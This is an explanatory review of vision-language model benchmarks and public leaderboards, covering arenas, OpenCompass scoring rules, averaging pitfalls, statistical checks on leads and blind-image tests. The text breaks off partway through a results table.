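# Vision-language model benchmarks and the problem of choosing a model from public leaderboards

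## Vision-language models and the rankings used to compare them

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, it can respond to a written request, called a prompt, about a photograph, scanned page or screenshot. The chat assistants of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can do this, as can many models that anyone may download and run. Public rankings compare these models mainly by their average scores on fixed sets of questions or by users' votes between pairs of answers.

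In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts those lists into the same form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and prompt as one sequence and generates its answer one word or part of a word at a time. Detail can be lost before the language model receives anything, for example when the software shrinks a full-page scan to fit the encoder and the small print blurs.

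Firms commonly use vision-language models to read documents, for example to extract the supplier, date and total from a scanned invoice. Other firms use them to interpret charts or to inspect products for defects such as scratches, and blind people use them to get descriptions of the scene in front of them. In *The Multimodal Arena is Here!*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) name captions, maths questions, document understanding, explanations of memes and story writing as the requests they saw most often from members of the public. The errors that matter differ greatly between these jobs. A scene description can be worded in many ways and still be good, but an invoice total is useless if one digit is wrong. The job for which a buyer wants to deploy a model is the buyer's target task. How useful a public ranking is to the buyer depends heavily on how closely its tests resemble that task.

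### Fixed tests and arenas

A fixed test, or static benchmark, gives every model the same images and questions and scores the answers by the same rule. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathVista MINI* page describes one with 1,000 mathematical questions about images, some multiple choice and some free response, in which an answer counts as correct when it matches the stored one. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by one score, which may come from a single fixed test or an average over several.

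An arena is a website that compares models using votes from users rather than stored answers. In each comparison, called a battle, a user votes between the answers of two anonymous models. In the setup that *VisionArena* (2025) documents, the user uploads an image with the first message, and the site picks two models at random to reply. The site reveals which models wrote the replies only after the user votes for the better one. It calculates a score for each model from many such votes, using a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model.

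The table below shows one question from each kind of ranking. The first comes from Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a fixed test of 161 tasks on scientific images. The question's image shows a gel, which laboratories use to separate proteins by size, so a protein's height on the gel indicates its weight in kilodaltons (kDa). The second is a prompt that a user typed into an arena in 2024.

| | Fixed test (Artificial Analysis) | Arena (Chou and colleagues) |
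|---|---|---|
| Image | A gel with numbered protein spots | A logo for a planned business in guidance and relaxation |
| Request | Find spot 22 and estimate its weight range from the vertical axis | Rate the logo out of ten for feel, memorability and scalability, ignoring colour |
| Two answers | GPT-6 Astra: 40–50 kDa. Grok 4.7: 50–70 kDa | GPT-4 Turbo: 8/10. Gemini 1.5 Pro: 3/10 |
| What decides | The reference answer, 40–50 kDa | The user's vote |

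Grok 4.7 got the gel wrong after 27 turns, in which it looked at the image 20 times. Artificial Analysis suspects that the model measured the position of the printed label "22" instead of the faint spot nearby. Anyone can repeat that check, but the logo has no equivalent check because 8 and 3 are both defensible and the vote records which review one person preferred.

Some arena prompts have a right answer. In one example from Chou and colleagues, a user uploaded a pattern of coloured circles and asked what the number was. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 8, and Claude 3 Haiku answered that the image contained no number. At least one of them was wrong, but the arena has no answer key, so the result depends on what the voter could see in the image and whether the voter cared which answer was correct.

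The definition of a fixed test should include its scoring rule, because the rule alone can change the result. Artificial Analysis runs every VIALS-AA task three times and gives credit only if the model is right all three times, reasoning that scientists cannot rely on a result that changes between runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, so a leaderboard that required only one correct run would have shown them as nearly equal. Under the stricter rule, Kimi scored 45% and GPT-6 Astra 63%.

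### From question answering datasets to arenas

Fixed tests for these models grew out of visual question answering, a research task in which a program answers a short question about a photograph. The best-known dataset, VQA, appeared in 2015 and had ten human answers to each question, most of them a word or two long, such as "yes", "2" or "red". Narrower datasets followed, including TextVQA (2019) for text in photographs, DocVQA (2020) for scanned documents and ChartQA (2022) for charts. Researchers then usually trained a separate model for each dataset, so there was little need for a single table ranking models across all of them.

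In 2023, general-purpose models arrived that could attempt any of these tasks without special training. Researchers responded with broad tests. MMBench sorts multiple-choice questions by the ability they require, MathVista collects mathematical problems with figures, and MMMU draws on college-level material in 30 subjects, from art history to electronics. MMStar and MMMU-Pro, which followed in 2024, were designed to exclude questions that a model could answer without the picture.

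With a dozen or more tests in circulation, each developer could report the ones on which its own model scored well. Open leaderboards addressed this by having a third party run many models through many tests with the same software and publish all the results. OpenCompass, an evaluation project with roots at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, built the most prominent one, the *Open VLM Leaderboard*. It collects results from VLMEvalKit, the project's evaluation harness, which sends test questions to a model, reads its answers and scores them. The harness now supports more than 330 tests and more than 450 model configurations.

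Arenas began to cover images in 2024. A group called WildVision ran one, *vision-arena*, as an app on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The larger one grew out of Chatbot Arena, a University of California, Berkeley project that had been collecting votes on text answers since April 2023 and added image support in June 2024. Between 10 and 25 June, Chou and colleagues gathered 17,429 votes on nine models. GPT-4o ranked first with 1226 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked second with 1209.

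The order of models in that first table was close to that of the text leaderboard, but the exceptions were already a reason to rank image skills separately. Voters placed Claude 3 Opus well above Gemini 1.5 Flash on text but level with it on images, so the text ranks would have misled a buyer choosing between them for image tasks.

The arena also produced *VisionArena*, a dataset of 230,000 conversations from 73,000 users in 138 languages. Of these conversations, 30,000 are battles with votes. *VisionArena* argues that most visual question answering datasets consist of closed-ended problems or synthetic scenarios, while real users also make open-ended requests. The argument is fair, but it doesn't show that visitors to a free website ask what a paying business would ask, and neither does the size of the dataset.

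### Who runs the rankings in late 2026

The Berkeley project became a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. The company, Arena Intelligence Inc., reports more than 10 million monthly users, over 82 million votes across all its leaderboards and an annualized run rate of $100 million (Arena, 2026). When it announced the release of its full ranking history, Arena counted ten separate arenas. The two that matter most for vision-language models are Vision, which covers prompts with images, and Document, which has its own leaderboard. The others rank models on text, search and coding, or on generating pictures and video rather than understanding them.

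The Vision leaderboard had nine models in 2024. LMArena's *Vision Arena* (2025) table listed 79 models and 532,681 votes on 6 October 2025. By 13 March 2026, the same table, as published by Arena (2026), listed 102 models and 694,202 votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records the addition of six models on 9 October and another on 19 October.

OpenCompass, which ranks models on fixed tests, has several leaderboards besides its main one, including ones for MMBench, reasoning, spatial understanding and video. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, publishes scores and costs. Its VIALS-AA leaderboard, which opened in November 2026, uses a test devised by another company, Handshake AI. Gemini 4 Carbon led at launch with 64%, two tasks out of 161 ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

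Universities also publish rankings. 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues (2026), at the University of Hong Kong's business school, compared 28 models on perception, reasoning, aesthetic judgement and safety in *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告（2026）*, an annual report on image understanding. They wrote their own questions to make cheating harder. They found that basic perception was mature across the field, and that reasoning and aesthetic judgement separated strong models from weak ones. If this holds more widely, many models may be adequate for a buyer with a simple recognition task, and a ranking dominated by hard reasoning questions may exaggerate the differences that matter to that buyer.

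The publishers of these tables disagree on what they are good for. Ant Research NLP offers its public catalogue of vision-language tests and scores as a reference for model selection. The Chinese technology site IT之家 warns in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's leaderboards, that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and do not measure absolute ability, that readers should not compare one board with another, and that gaps within the margin of error count as ties.

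### The buyer's problem

Suppose a firm wants a model to read supplier invoices and turns to Arena's Vision table of 13 March 2026. The table has 102 rows, each with a rank, a score, a number of votes, a price and a limit on how much input the model can take at once. Each row also has a rank spread, which Arena's help pages define as the range of ranks the model could hold given the uncertainty in its score.

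The top model, from Google, scored 1288, give or take 8. It cost $2 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $12 per million of output. Another Google model, in fourth place, scored 1274 at a quarter of that price. Further down, Arena listed two OpenAI models with the same score, 1226, one at $75 per million input tokens and the other at $1.25. Even a buyer who trusts the scores completely therefore needs to compare prices too. None of the columns covers invoices specifically. The Document board, which sounds closer to the job, also ranks models by votes, and a voter may well prefer a clear, helpful summary to a bare list of correct figures.

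The model the firm has in mind may also be missing from a leaderboard. Arena added Google's Gemini 4 Argon to its text, coding and agent boards on 30 September 2026, but its log to 26 October shows no Gemini 4 model added to its Vision board. Less than two weeks later a related model, Gemini 4 Carbon, topped the VIALS-AA table. During those weeks a buyer who looked only at the Vision board could have overlooked one of the strongest model families for image work.

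The firm also cannot simply choose the model that ranks first most often. In the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, IT之家 reported Gemini 4 Carbon first on Arena's general board and fourth on its board for building web pages. Claude Fable 5.2 was first for web pages and for agent work, where a model carries out tasks over many steps, but eighth on the general board. Some of these entries used different effort settings, and the gaps near the top of the general board are small. Rankings also vary within a single test. Gemini 4 Carbon leads VIALS-AA overall, but Artificial Analysis found it ahead in only three of the eight scientific domains.

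Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) note in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* that the best model can vary from task to task, and that a user deploys only the top pick, not the whole ranking. The 43 models they study are of an older type that matches an image to one of a list of class names and writes no text, so their numbers do not carry over directly to chat assistants. The same reasoning still applies to choosing an assistant, because a ranking can be right about 40 models out of 43 and still have the wrong one at the top.

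The obvious way to choose a model is to test the candidates on labelled examples of the target task, which Kwon and colleagues describe as the conventional method. Someone has to collect the images and write the correct answers, which often costs more than running the models. In VIALS-AA, where models work through many steps per question, Artificial Analysis measured costs from $0.02 to $1.77 per task, so running all 161 tasks once would cost about $3 with the cheapest model and $285 with the most expensive. But there are many models to choose from, and Stanford AIMS Lab holds results for 263 on MathVista MINI alone. Few buyers will test that many, and most will use a public table at least to decide which few to try.

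## How fixed tests are scored and averaged into a ranking

A fixed-test leaderboard gives each model one average score. That score depends on many decisions by whoever runs the tests, including how to word each question, how to interpret the reply, how to score refusals and which tests to count. As a result, two organisations can put the same questions to the same model and publish different scores. The Open VLM Leaderboard is a useful example because OpenCompass publishes its software and rules as well as its results.

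### One question's path through the harness

Duan, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe the evaluation harness behind the leaderboard in *VLMEvalKit*, a report they keep updating. The harness stores each test as a file with one question per line. A line typically holds an index number, the question, the correct answer, the image encoded as text and, for a multiple-choice question, the options. For example, a line might hold a bar chart of a shop's monthly sales, the question "In which month were sales highest?", the options March, April, May and June, and the correct answer, C.

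The harness first builds a prompt from this line. The default template in VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart* puts any hint first, then the question and the lettered options, and ends with "Please select the correct answer from the options above." A model's developers can replace the default with their own wording. The developers of InternVL and Qwen2-VL, two families of downloadable models, have done this for many tests, so two models in the same column may have answered differently worded questions. A model can therefore gain points because its developers put more work into the prompt. There is still a case for allowing custom prompts, since a buyer would probably also use the format that suits the model.

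Image size can vary too. For the Qwen-VL models, the harness sets a minimum of about 1 million pixels and a maximum of about 12.8 million. Qwen's official demo uses that same 1 million as its maximum, with a minimum of about 200,000. According to VLMEvalKit's documentation, the larger sizes help with tasks that need high resolution, such as understanding documents. A firm that ran one of these models on invoices with the demo's settings might therefore get worse results than the leaderboard suggests.

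The model then replies in its own words. Some tests, in their original form, skip this step. SEEDBench, for example, calculates which option the model assigns the highest probability, without asking it to write anything. A written reply is closer to how people use these models, but the harness then has to determine which option the reply means, a step called answer extraction.

VLMEvalKit first tries exact matching by looking for an option's letter or text in the reply. If the correct option is "C. May", the reply "Sales peaked in May, so the answer is C" matches. "The tallest bar is the one for the fifth month of the year" is also correct but contains neither "C" nor "May", so VLMEvalKit uses a language model to pick the option closest in meaning. If the user has not set up access to such a model, VLMEvalKit uses only exact matching, and a model that answers in an unusual style can lose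 points for correct answers.

Changing how answers are extracted can change a model's scores even when the model stays the same. In August 2025 VLMEvalKit's developers began sending more replies to the language model instead of relying on matching, and *A Toolkit for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models* records a slight rise in multiple-choice scores as a result. The harness also saved replies in Excel files, whose cells hold at most 32,767 characters, so when a model wrote out very long reasoning before answering, the file could lose the end of the reply, which is usually where the answer is. Since September 2025 users have been able to save replies in another format and separate the reasoning from the answer, but both options are off by default.

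After extracting an answer, the harness compares it with the stored one and records the item as right or wrong. For MMBench, OpenCompass applies a stricter rule called CircularEval. The harness asks the chart question four times, moving each option along one place each time, and gives the model credit only if it picks May in all four versions. A model that guesses at random would get an ordinary four-option question right 25% of the time but would pass all four versions only about 0.4% of the time, and a model that always chose A would never pass. Duan and colleagues adopted the method because they found that the order of the options can strongly influence a model's answers.

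Open-ended questions often have no answer options to match a reply against. For MM-Vet, which uses such questions, a second model, called a judge, compares the reply with a reference answer and assigns a score. The judge affects the score much more here than in answer extraction, where it only identifies which option the model chose. According to OpenCompass' *OpenVLM Leaderboard*, the judge for MM-Vet is a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. OpenCompass runs the grading only once because published results varied little between repeated gradings. However, the judge could still consistently score a certain style of answer higher, and repeated gradings would not reveal this.

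Models sometimes refuse to answer a question, and OpenCompass counts a refusal on MMStar as a wrong answer. It also warns that its OCRBench score for GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model, may be too low, because OpenAI's safety system blocked 12% of the questions. Counting refusals as errors is reasonable for a buyer whose images would trigger the same filter, but it understates the model's ability for everyone else.

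Scores from different sources are hard to compare because so many settings are involved. VLMEvalKit is not intended to reproduce the exact figures in each test's original paper. Even running the same harness may produce different scores from the leaderboard's, because versions of the underlying software libraries differ. Comparing two models within one table is safer than comparing one model's leaderboard score with another's from a press release.

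### The eight tests in the default average

The leaderboard has results for about 30 tests, but its main table averages eight by default. The last column below gives the lowest and highest scores among the top ten models on 17 September 2025, from the table Duan and colleagues published.

| Test | What it covers | How OpenCompass scores it | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench v1.1 | General abilities | Multiple choice with CircularEval, average of the English and Chinese versions | 86.2–88.3 |
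| MMStar | 1,500 questions chosen because they need the image | Multiple choice | 72.6–82.1 |
| MMMU | 900 college-level questions | Mostly multiple choice | 62.4–81.8 |
| MathVista | 1,000 mathematical questions with images | Matching, with GPT-4 Turbo as a fallback for extraction | 72.8–82.8 |
| HallusionBench | Original and altered images | Yes or no | 58.4–67.1 |
| AI2D | Diagrams | Multiple choice | 86.1–90.2 |
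| OCRBench | Reading text in images | Points out of 1,000, divided by 10 | 80.7–95.0 |
| MM-Vet | Open-ended questions | Grades from GPT-4 Turbo | 74.6–89.4 |

All eight tests have the same weight in the average, but those with more widely spread scores have more influence on the order of the models. The top ten models were within 2.1 points of each other on MMBench and spread over 19.4 points on MMMU. Dropping MMMU could therefore change the order at the top a lot, but dropping MMBench would hardly change it. AIMS's *MMBench V1.1 recorded answers*, a database entry with results for 251 models, marks MMBench as saturated, meaning that a high score no longer helps a buyer much in judging which of the leading models is better.

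MMMU has two scoring rules that are easy to miss. The first affects models that cannot take alternating images and text. They skip questions with several images, and these are marked wrong. OpenCompass counts 42 such questions among 1,050 (a set that includes 150 development questions outside the reported score), so the rule can lower a model's score by about four points. This matters to a firm that sends multi-page invoices, but not to one that sends a single photograph at a time. The second rule applies to 62 questions that originally asked for a free answer, which the harness turns into a choice between the correct answer and "Other Answers".

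HallusionBench shows how much a score can depend on the unit that the scorer counts. One of its examples pairs a drawing of two orange circles of the same size with an altered copy in which the right circle is larger. For each drawing, the model answers yes or no to whether the right circle is the same size as the left one, whether it is larger and whether it is smaller. A model that misses the alteration and answers yes, no and no both times gets all three questions right for the original and one of three for the copy.

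OpenCompass reports three accuracies for this test. The model scores 67% (four out of six) when every answer counts separately, 50% when a drawing counts only if the model answers all its questions correctly, and 33% when a question counts only if the model answers it correctly for both drawings. The one question it answers correctly for both has the same answer each time. The last figure is the most useful if the buyer needs a model that detects changes, for example between a photograph of an undamaged part and one with a scratch.

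None of the eight tests consists of invoices. OCRBench is the closest, since it tests reading, and it supplies an eighth of the average.

### From test scores to a rank

OpenCompass converts every score to a scale from 0 to 100 before averaging. Most tests already use percentages, but OCRBench is scored out of 1,000, so the leaderboard divides its scores by 10. It divides scores on MME, an optional test scored out of 2,800, by 28. The average score is the unweighted mean of the converted scores, rounded to one decimal place.

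The leaderboard also calculates an average rank. A model's rank on each test is one more than the number of models that scored higher, and its average rank is the mean of these ranks, so lower is better. The two methods can order models differently. In the invented example below, A and B are the only models.

| | Documents | Charts | Mathematics | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
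| Model A | 95 | 80 | 50 | 75 | 1.33 |
| Model B | 85 | 78 | 68 | 77 | 1.67 |

B's average score is two points higher than A's, although A wins two of the three tests and scores 10 points higher on documents. B's lead comes entirely from mathematics, which a firm that processes invoices may not need. If mathematics counted for less than a quarter of the total, and documents and charts split the rest equally, A would lead.

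Average rank puts A first because it ignores the size of each win. That seems better for this firm, but the result depends on which other models are in the table. If five more models joined, all scoring between 50 and 68 on mathematics and below both A and B on the other tests, A would drop from second to seventh in mathematics. Its average rank would become 3 while B's stayed at 1.67, so B would lead even though neither model had changed. An early version of OpenCompass' *OpenVLM Leaderboard* sorted models by average rank over ten tests. The current one sorts by average score, which at least does not change when someone adds a weak model.

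Missing results affect the ranking more than either averaging method does. If a model lacks a score for any of the selected tests, the leaderboard gives it no average score or average rank and lists it below every model with a full set. For example, a model C with 99 on documents, 90 on charts and no result for mathematics would appear below both A and B. This is fairer than averaging whatever results exist, which would reward developers for leaving out difficult tests, but a reader who looks only at the top of the table will miss C.

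Users can avoid this by choosing the tests themselves, since OpenCompass recalculates both averages for the tests they select. If they selected only documents and charts, C would lead with 94.5, followed by A with 87.5 and B with 81.5.

On 17 September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and JT-VL-Chat-V3.0 both had an average score of 79.9, but their scores on individual tests differed widely. On OCRBench, JT-VL-Chat scored 95.0 and GPT-5 scored 80.7. On MMMU, GPT-5 scored 81.8 and JT-VL-Chat scored 68.7. These scores favored JT-VL-Chat for reading text and GPT-5 for answering college-level questions. The results are more than a year old, so they are more useful as an example of how averaging works than as a guide to choosing a model now.

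Changing the set of tests can also change which models rank near the top. OpenCompass keeps a separate reasoning leaderboard that averages six tests of mathematics and logic. GPT-5 shared fifth place in the general table, 2.3 points behind the leader, but was second in the reasoning table of 21 November 2025, 0.4 points behind. Duan and colleagues describe the eight-test average as a reliable indicator of general capabilities. That may well be true, but the average weights all eight tests equally, and few buyers' needs match that weighting.

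### How often a higher average reflects a consistent lead

An average can hide a lopsided result like B's, and it would be useful to know how often that happens. Oh (2026), in *Position*, tried to measure it on ten public leaderboards, one of them the Open VLM Leaderboard as it stood on 17 September 2025. The leaderboard then listed 284 models. Oh took the 20 with the highest averages over 29 tests, compared each with every other, which makes 190 pairs, and applied three checks to the model with the higher average in each pair:

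- The effect size is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the lead from test to test. It is large when a model leads by a similar amount everywhere. A pair fails at 0.2 or below, where the average lead is at most a fifth of its usual variation.
- The win rate is the share of tests on which the model with the higher average actually scores higher. A pair fails at 60% or below.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tests that someone would have to remove for the lead to disappear. A pair fails at 20% or below, which with 29 tests means that removing five or fewer is enough.

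Model B fails the first two checks. Its leads over A are −10, −2 and 18 points, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 14.4, so the effect size is 0.14. Its win rate is 33%. It passes the third check only because there are so few tests. Removing mathematics alone reverses the order, but that one test is 33% of the total. No comparison based on four tests or fewer can fail this check, so it is of no use for small averages.

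Of the 190 pairs, 80 (42%) failed at least one check, and 77 of those failed on the breakdown point. Of all 190 pairs, 26% failed on effect size and 21% on win rate.

Oh gives the lead of the first model over the second as 1.92 points, or 1.05%, which implies an average score of about 183. That is impossible if every test runs from 0 to 100, so some tests probably kept their original scales. If MME was scored out of 2,800 and OCRBench out of 1,000, a strong model with 2,400 and 900 on those tests and 75 on each of the other 27 would average about 184. The leaderboard itself converts these scores to a scale of 0 to 100. In its eight-test table for the same day, the first two models had 82.2 and 80.7.

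A lead of one percentage point on MME would then count as much as a lead of 28 points on an ordinary test. MME could decide many of the pairs by itself, and removing it would reverse them, which is what the breakdown point detects. The effect size is distorted in a similar way. The win rate is less affected because it counts wins regardless of size, but the average still determines which model is called the winner. The 42% is therefore probably a poor estimate for a properly converted average, and it could be too high.

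Other results in the study do not have this problem. For each pair, Oh also ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard check of whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another. It uses the order of the differences instead of their raw size, so a single benchmark with a huge scale cannot dominate it. The difference was statistically significant in 64% of pairs among the top 20 Open VLM models, leaving about a third without a clear winner. On MMLU, a text-only test whose 57 subjects all use the same scale, 39% of pairs among the top 20 models failed at least one of the three checks.

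On MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top ten models failed a check, compared with 20% among the top 60. Models near the top have similar scores, so a few subjects can decide their order. A leaderboard is therefore more useful for separating strong models from mediocre ones than for choosing among the strongest. The failure rate was also higher with all 57 subjects (39% of pairs) than with a sample of seven (30%).

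In reply to the objection that an engineer with a deadline cannot run a statistical analysis for every choice, Oh agrees that averages help people find good models and that choosing the model with the highest average is often reasonable. But the highest average does not justify claiming that a model is better in general, because the model may still do badly on the task that matters. For example, someone who picks a model for chemistry tutoring by its overall MMLU score may find that it is weak at chemistry.

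That answer is convincing, but the three checks would not necessarily protect the chemistry tutor. In OpenCompass's September 2025 table, SenseNova-V6-5-Pro ranks first and CongRong-v2.0 second. SenseNova scores higher on six of the eight tests, the effect size is about 0.46, and reversing the order would require removing three tests, so its lead easily passes every check. But CongRong scores 92.7 on OCRBench and SenseNova 88.5, so a firm with invoices to read has reason to prefer CongRong. A consistent lead is good evidence about tasks that resemble the average of the tests, but for a particular task, the score on the most similar test is usually a better guide.

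### Private questions, tools and repeated runs

The tests in the default average date from 2024 or earlier, and their questions are public. OpenCompass has since added a set of tests whose questions it keeps private, partly to prevent contamination (the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data). In Duan and colleagues' results up to February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 66.6, and no model scored above 42 on spatial understanding. Claude Opus 4.6 was sixth overall. Among the top ten models, it scored highest on creative tasks, such as writing a travel journal from pictures, and second lowest on general perception.

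VIALS-AA, the November 2026 test of scientific images, changes the procedure as well as the questions. In the process described above, a model sees the image once and replies once. Artificial Analysis instead runs the 161 VIALS-AA tasks with a harness called Stirrup, which lets the model write and run code, enlarge or crop the image, and look at the result before it continues. The model can take any number of steps within the harness's limits before submitting an answer.

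Models used this freedom differently on the gel question. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image to four times its size and gave the right answer in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It measured the positions of the reference bands in pixels, sharpened the contrast and calculated that the protein spot was at about 48.7 kDa and the printed number beside it at 53 kDa. These measurements support the explanation for Grok 4.7's wrong answer of 50–70 kDa, since the printed number falls inside that range and the spot does not.

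Making more tool calls did not reliably raise a model's score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60%, compared with 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Because the score reflects both tool use and image understanding, it may not predict results for a firm that plans to send an image and accept the first reply. An older test that allows only a single reply could be closer to that firm's conditions, even if its questions are easier.

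Gemini 4 Carbon's leading score of 64% means it solved 103 tasks in all three runs. The repeated runs also show how consistent each model is. Kimi K3.1 Pro was right in some runs and wrong in others on roughly 30% of the tasks, compared with about 12% for GPT-6 Astra. This difference matters to a firm that processes each invoice once without checking the result, and a test that runs each question only once cannot detect it.

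Costs vary far more than scores. Grok 4.7, the most expensive model, cost nearly 100 times as much per task as GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59% at $0.06 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, about three more tasks, at roughly 30 times the cost. At those rates, 10,000 images of similar difficulty would cost about $600 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $18,000 with Claude Opus 5.5. Simple images should cost less with any model because they need fewer steps, but the cost ratio between two models may also be different. These figures cover only the tested model's usage, not the judge model that checks the answers.

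### Uncertainty from the choice of questions

Gemini 4 Carbon led GPT-6 Astra by two tasks on VIALS-AA. A different selection of 161 scientific images might have put GPT-6 Astra first, and readers can't tell how likely that is from a leaderboard that prints only the scores.

If a test's questions are a random sample of those it could have included, a score of 64% on 161 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way. For a score of 80% on MathVista's 1,000 questions, the margin is about 2.5 points. By this rough measure, MathVista could not separate the two best scores in the September 2025 top ten, 82.8 and 82.3.

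This overstates the uncertainty when two models answer the same questions, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. The bootstrap accounts for this. A computer draws 161 tasks at random from the original 161, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and ranks the models on the new set. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often each model comes first, second and so on.

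Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra had different outcomes on 20 tasks, where Gemini did better on 11 and GPT-6 Astra on 9. GPT-6 Astra would then lead in roughly three of every ten redrawn tests. If they differed on only two tasks, both in Gemini's favour, GPT-6 Astra would never lead. The same two-task gap can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence, depending on the individual answers, and buyers can tell which only if the publisher releases those answers, as OpenCompass does for its leaderboard. The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from the selection of questions, not whether the questions resemble the buyer's task.

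One response to the weaknesses of averages is to publish several rankings instead of one. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that did this for systems that detect hallucinations, which are passages in a model's answer that sound plausible but do not match the image. Each system estimates the probability that each character of an answer belongs to a hallucination. The organisers compare these estimates with human annotations in three ways: how closely the probabilities follow the annotators' agreement, whether the system also names the right type of error, and how far the marked passages overlap. They rank the systems separately for each measure in Chinese, English, French and Italian, which makes 12 rankings.

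Someone who needs a detector for Italian can therefore look at the Italian results. The organisers also report errors written by people separately from errors made by models, so readers can see whether a system does equally well on both. But splitting the results leaves fewer examples in each group. The English test set has about 1,200 answers, of which 400 are by people, and a ranking based on those 400 will generally vary more between samples than one based on all 1,200. The problem is worse for VIALS-AA, whose 161 tasks cover eight scientific domains. Each domain has about 20 tasks on average, so one task can change a model's score in a domain by about 5 points.

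## How far fixed tests measure what a model sees

A fixed test gives credit for a right answer however the model arrived at it. If the question is "What colour is the toilet?" and the stored answer is "white", a model that ignores the photograph will usually be right. With enough questions like this, a model that is good with language can outrank one that is better at reading images, and a buyer can't tell from the score alone which kind of model ranked higher.

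### Ways to be right without looking closely

The simplest way to answer a multiple-choice question without using the image is to guess, and the options also give hints. In *DatBench*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 small models on AI2D, the diagram test in OpenCompass's default average. Average accuracy was 78% with the options and 41% when the models had to write the answer themselves. If the models knew 41% of the answers and guessed the rest at random from four options, they would have scored about 56%. The remaining 22 points probably come mostly from the options narrowing down the answer, though some may come from a judge model marking correct but unusually worded written answers as wrong.

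A model can also answer some questions from general knowledge, without using the image. Joshi and colleagues cite an AI2D question about how many stages a mosquito goes through (four). A question in a mathematics test needs no picture because it only asks how often the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30.

The answers in a test can also follow patterns. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in videos, are "2". In the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 that mention one. A model that picks up these patterns can score well without judging distances.

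Finally, a model may use the image only coarsely. If it recognises a kitchen, it can infer that there is a refrigerator without detecting one.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training does little to discourage this. Training reduces a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The lowest average loss a model can reach without using the image is H(A|Q), the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. With the image it is H(A|Q,V). The difference is the information that the image adds:

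I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V)

If 90% of the toilets in the training photographs are white and the rest are pink, ignoring the image adds only 0.47 bits per question to a model's loss, compared with 1 bit if the two colours were equally common. Training data also normally pairs each question with the right image, so training never penalises a confident answer when the image is missing.

### Asking the questions without the images

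Researchers can check how much a test depends on vision by running it blind, which means asking the model the same questions without the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this with four leading models of late 2025 on six widely used tests. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy.

Some of the accuracy that models keep without images comes from guessing. On a yes/no test, random guessing scores 50%, which is two thirds of the score of a model that gets 75% with images. Guessing explains much less on MMMU-Pro, where choosing at random among four options scores 25%. GPT-5.1 scored 48% there without images and 76% with them, even though the test's designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. Newer models know more than the ones used to filter the questions, and some may have seen the questions in training.

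Blind scores are high on the original MMMU too. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 52% of its multiple-choice questions without the images. In the LLaVA-OneVision model family, a larger language model raised the MMMU score more than access to the images did. MMMU also had the widest spread of scores among the top ten models in OpenCompass's September 2025 average, so knowledge and reasoning may have strongly influenced which model came first.

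Other tests depend much more on the image. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, took questions about 540 images from tests such as ChartQA and DocVQA and required open-ended answers. Six small downloadable models scored 40–69% with the images and 5–9% without them. Joshi and colleagues found that images raised accuracy by 60 points in counting but only 13 in mathematics. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten subject areas and found gains of 1 to 77 points. A buyer would learn more from a leaderboard that printed this gain next to each score.

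If a model can answer a question correctly without the image, a correct answer with the image is poor evidence that the model used it. The model may still have used the image, just as someone who knows the life cycle of a mosquito may still look at the diagram.

The result also depends on how researchers run the blind test. When Asadi and colleagues left the image out without telling GPT-5.1, the model often wrote as if it could see a picture. It scored higher this way on three tests than when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. Designers who use the "please guess" version to find weak questions will therefore miss some.

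### Weakening the image

Removing the whole image is a crude test, since a model might use the general scene and ignore the details. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) gradually damaged images instead. They tested seven downloadable models: three sizes of Qwen3-VL, plus LLaVA-1.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, InternVL3-8B and Molmo-7B. All are smaller than the leading commercial models.

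Their main test was POPE, which asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and is meant to catch models that report objects that aren't there. They first deleted image tokens, the numbers the encoder produces for each patch of the image, before these reached the language model. With three quarters of the tokens gone, accuracy fell by only about 3% for two of the models. But the encoder had already mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens may still describe the areas whose tokens were deleted.

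They then blacked out part of each picture or blended the picture with random noise. They added two tests: A-OKVQA, which has four options per question and often requires outside knowledge, and MME, which has yes/no questions on a range of skills. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the seven models.

| Image | POPE | A-OKVQA | MME |
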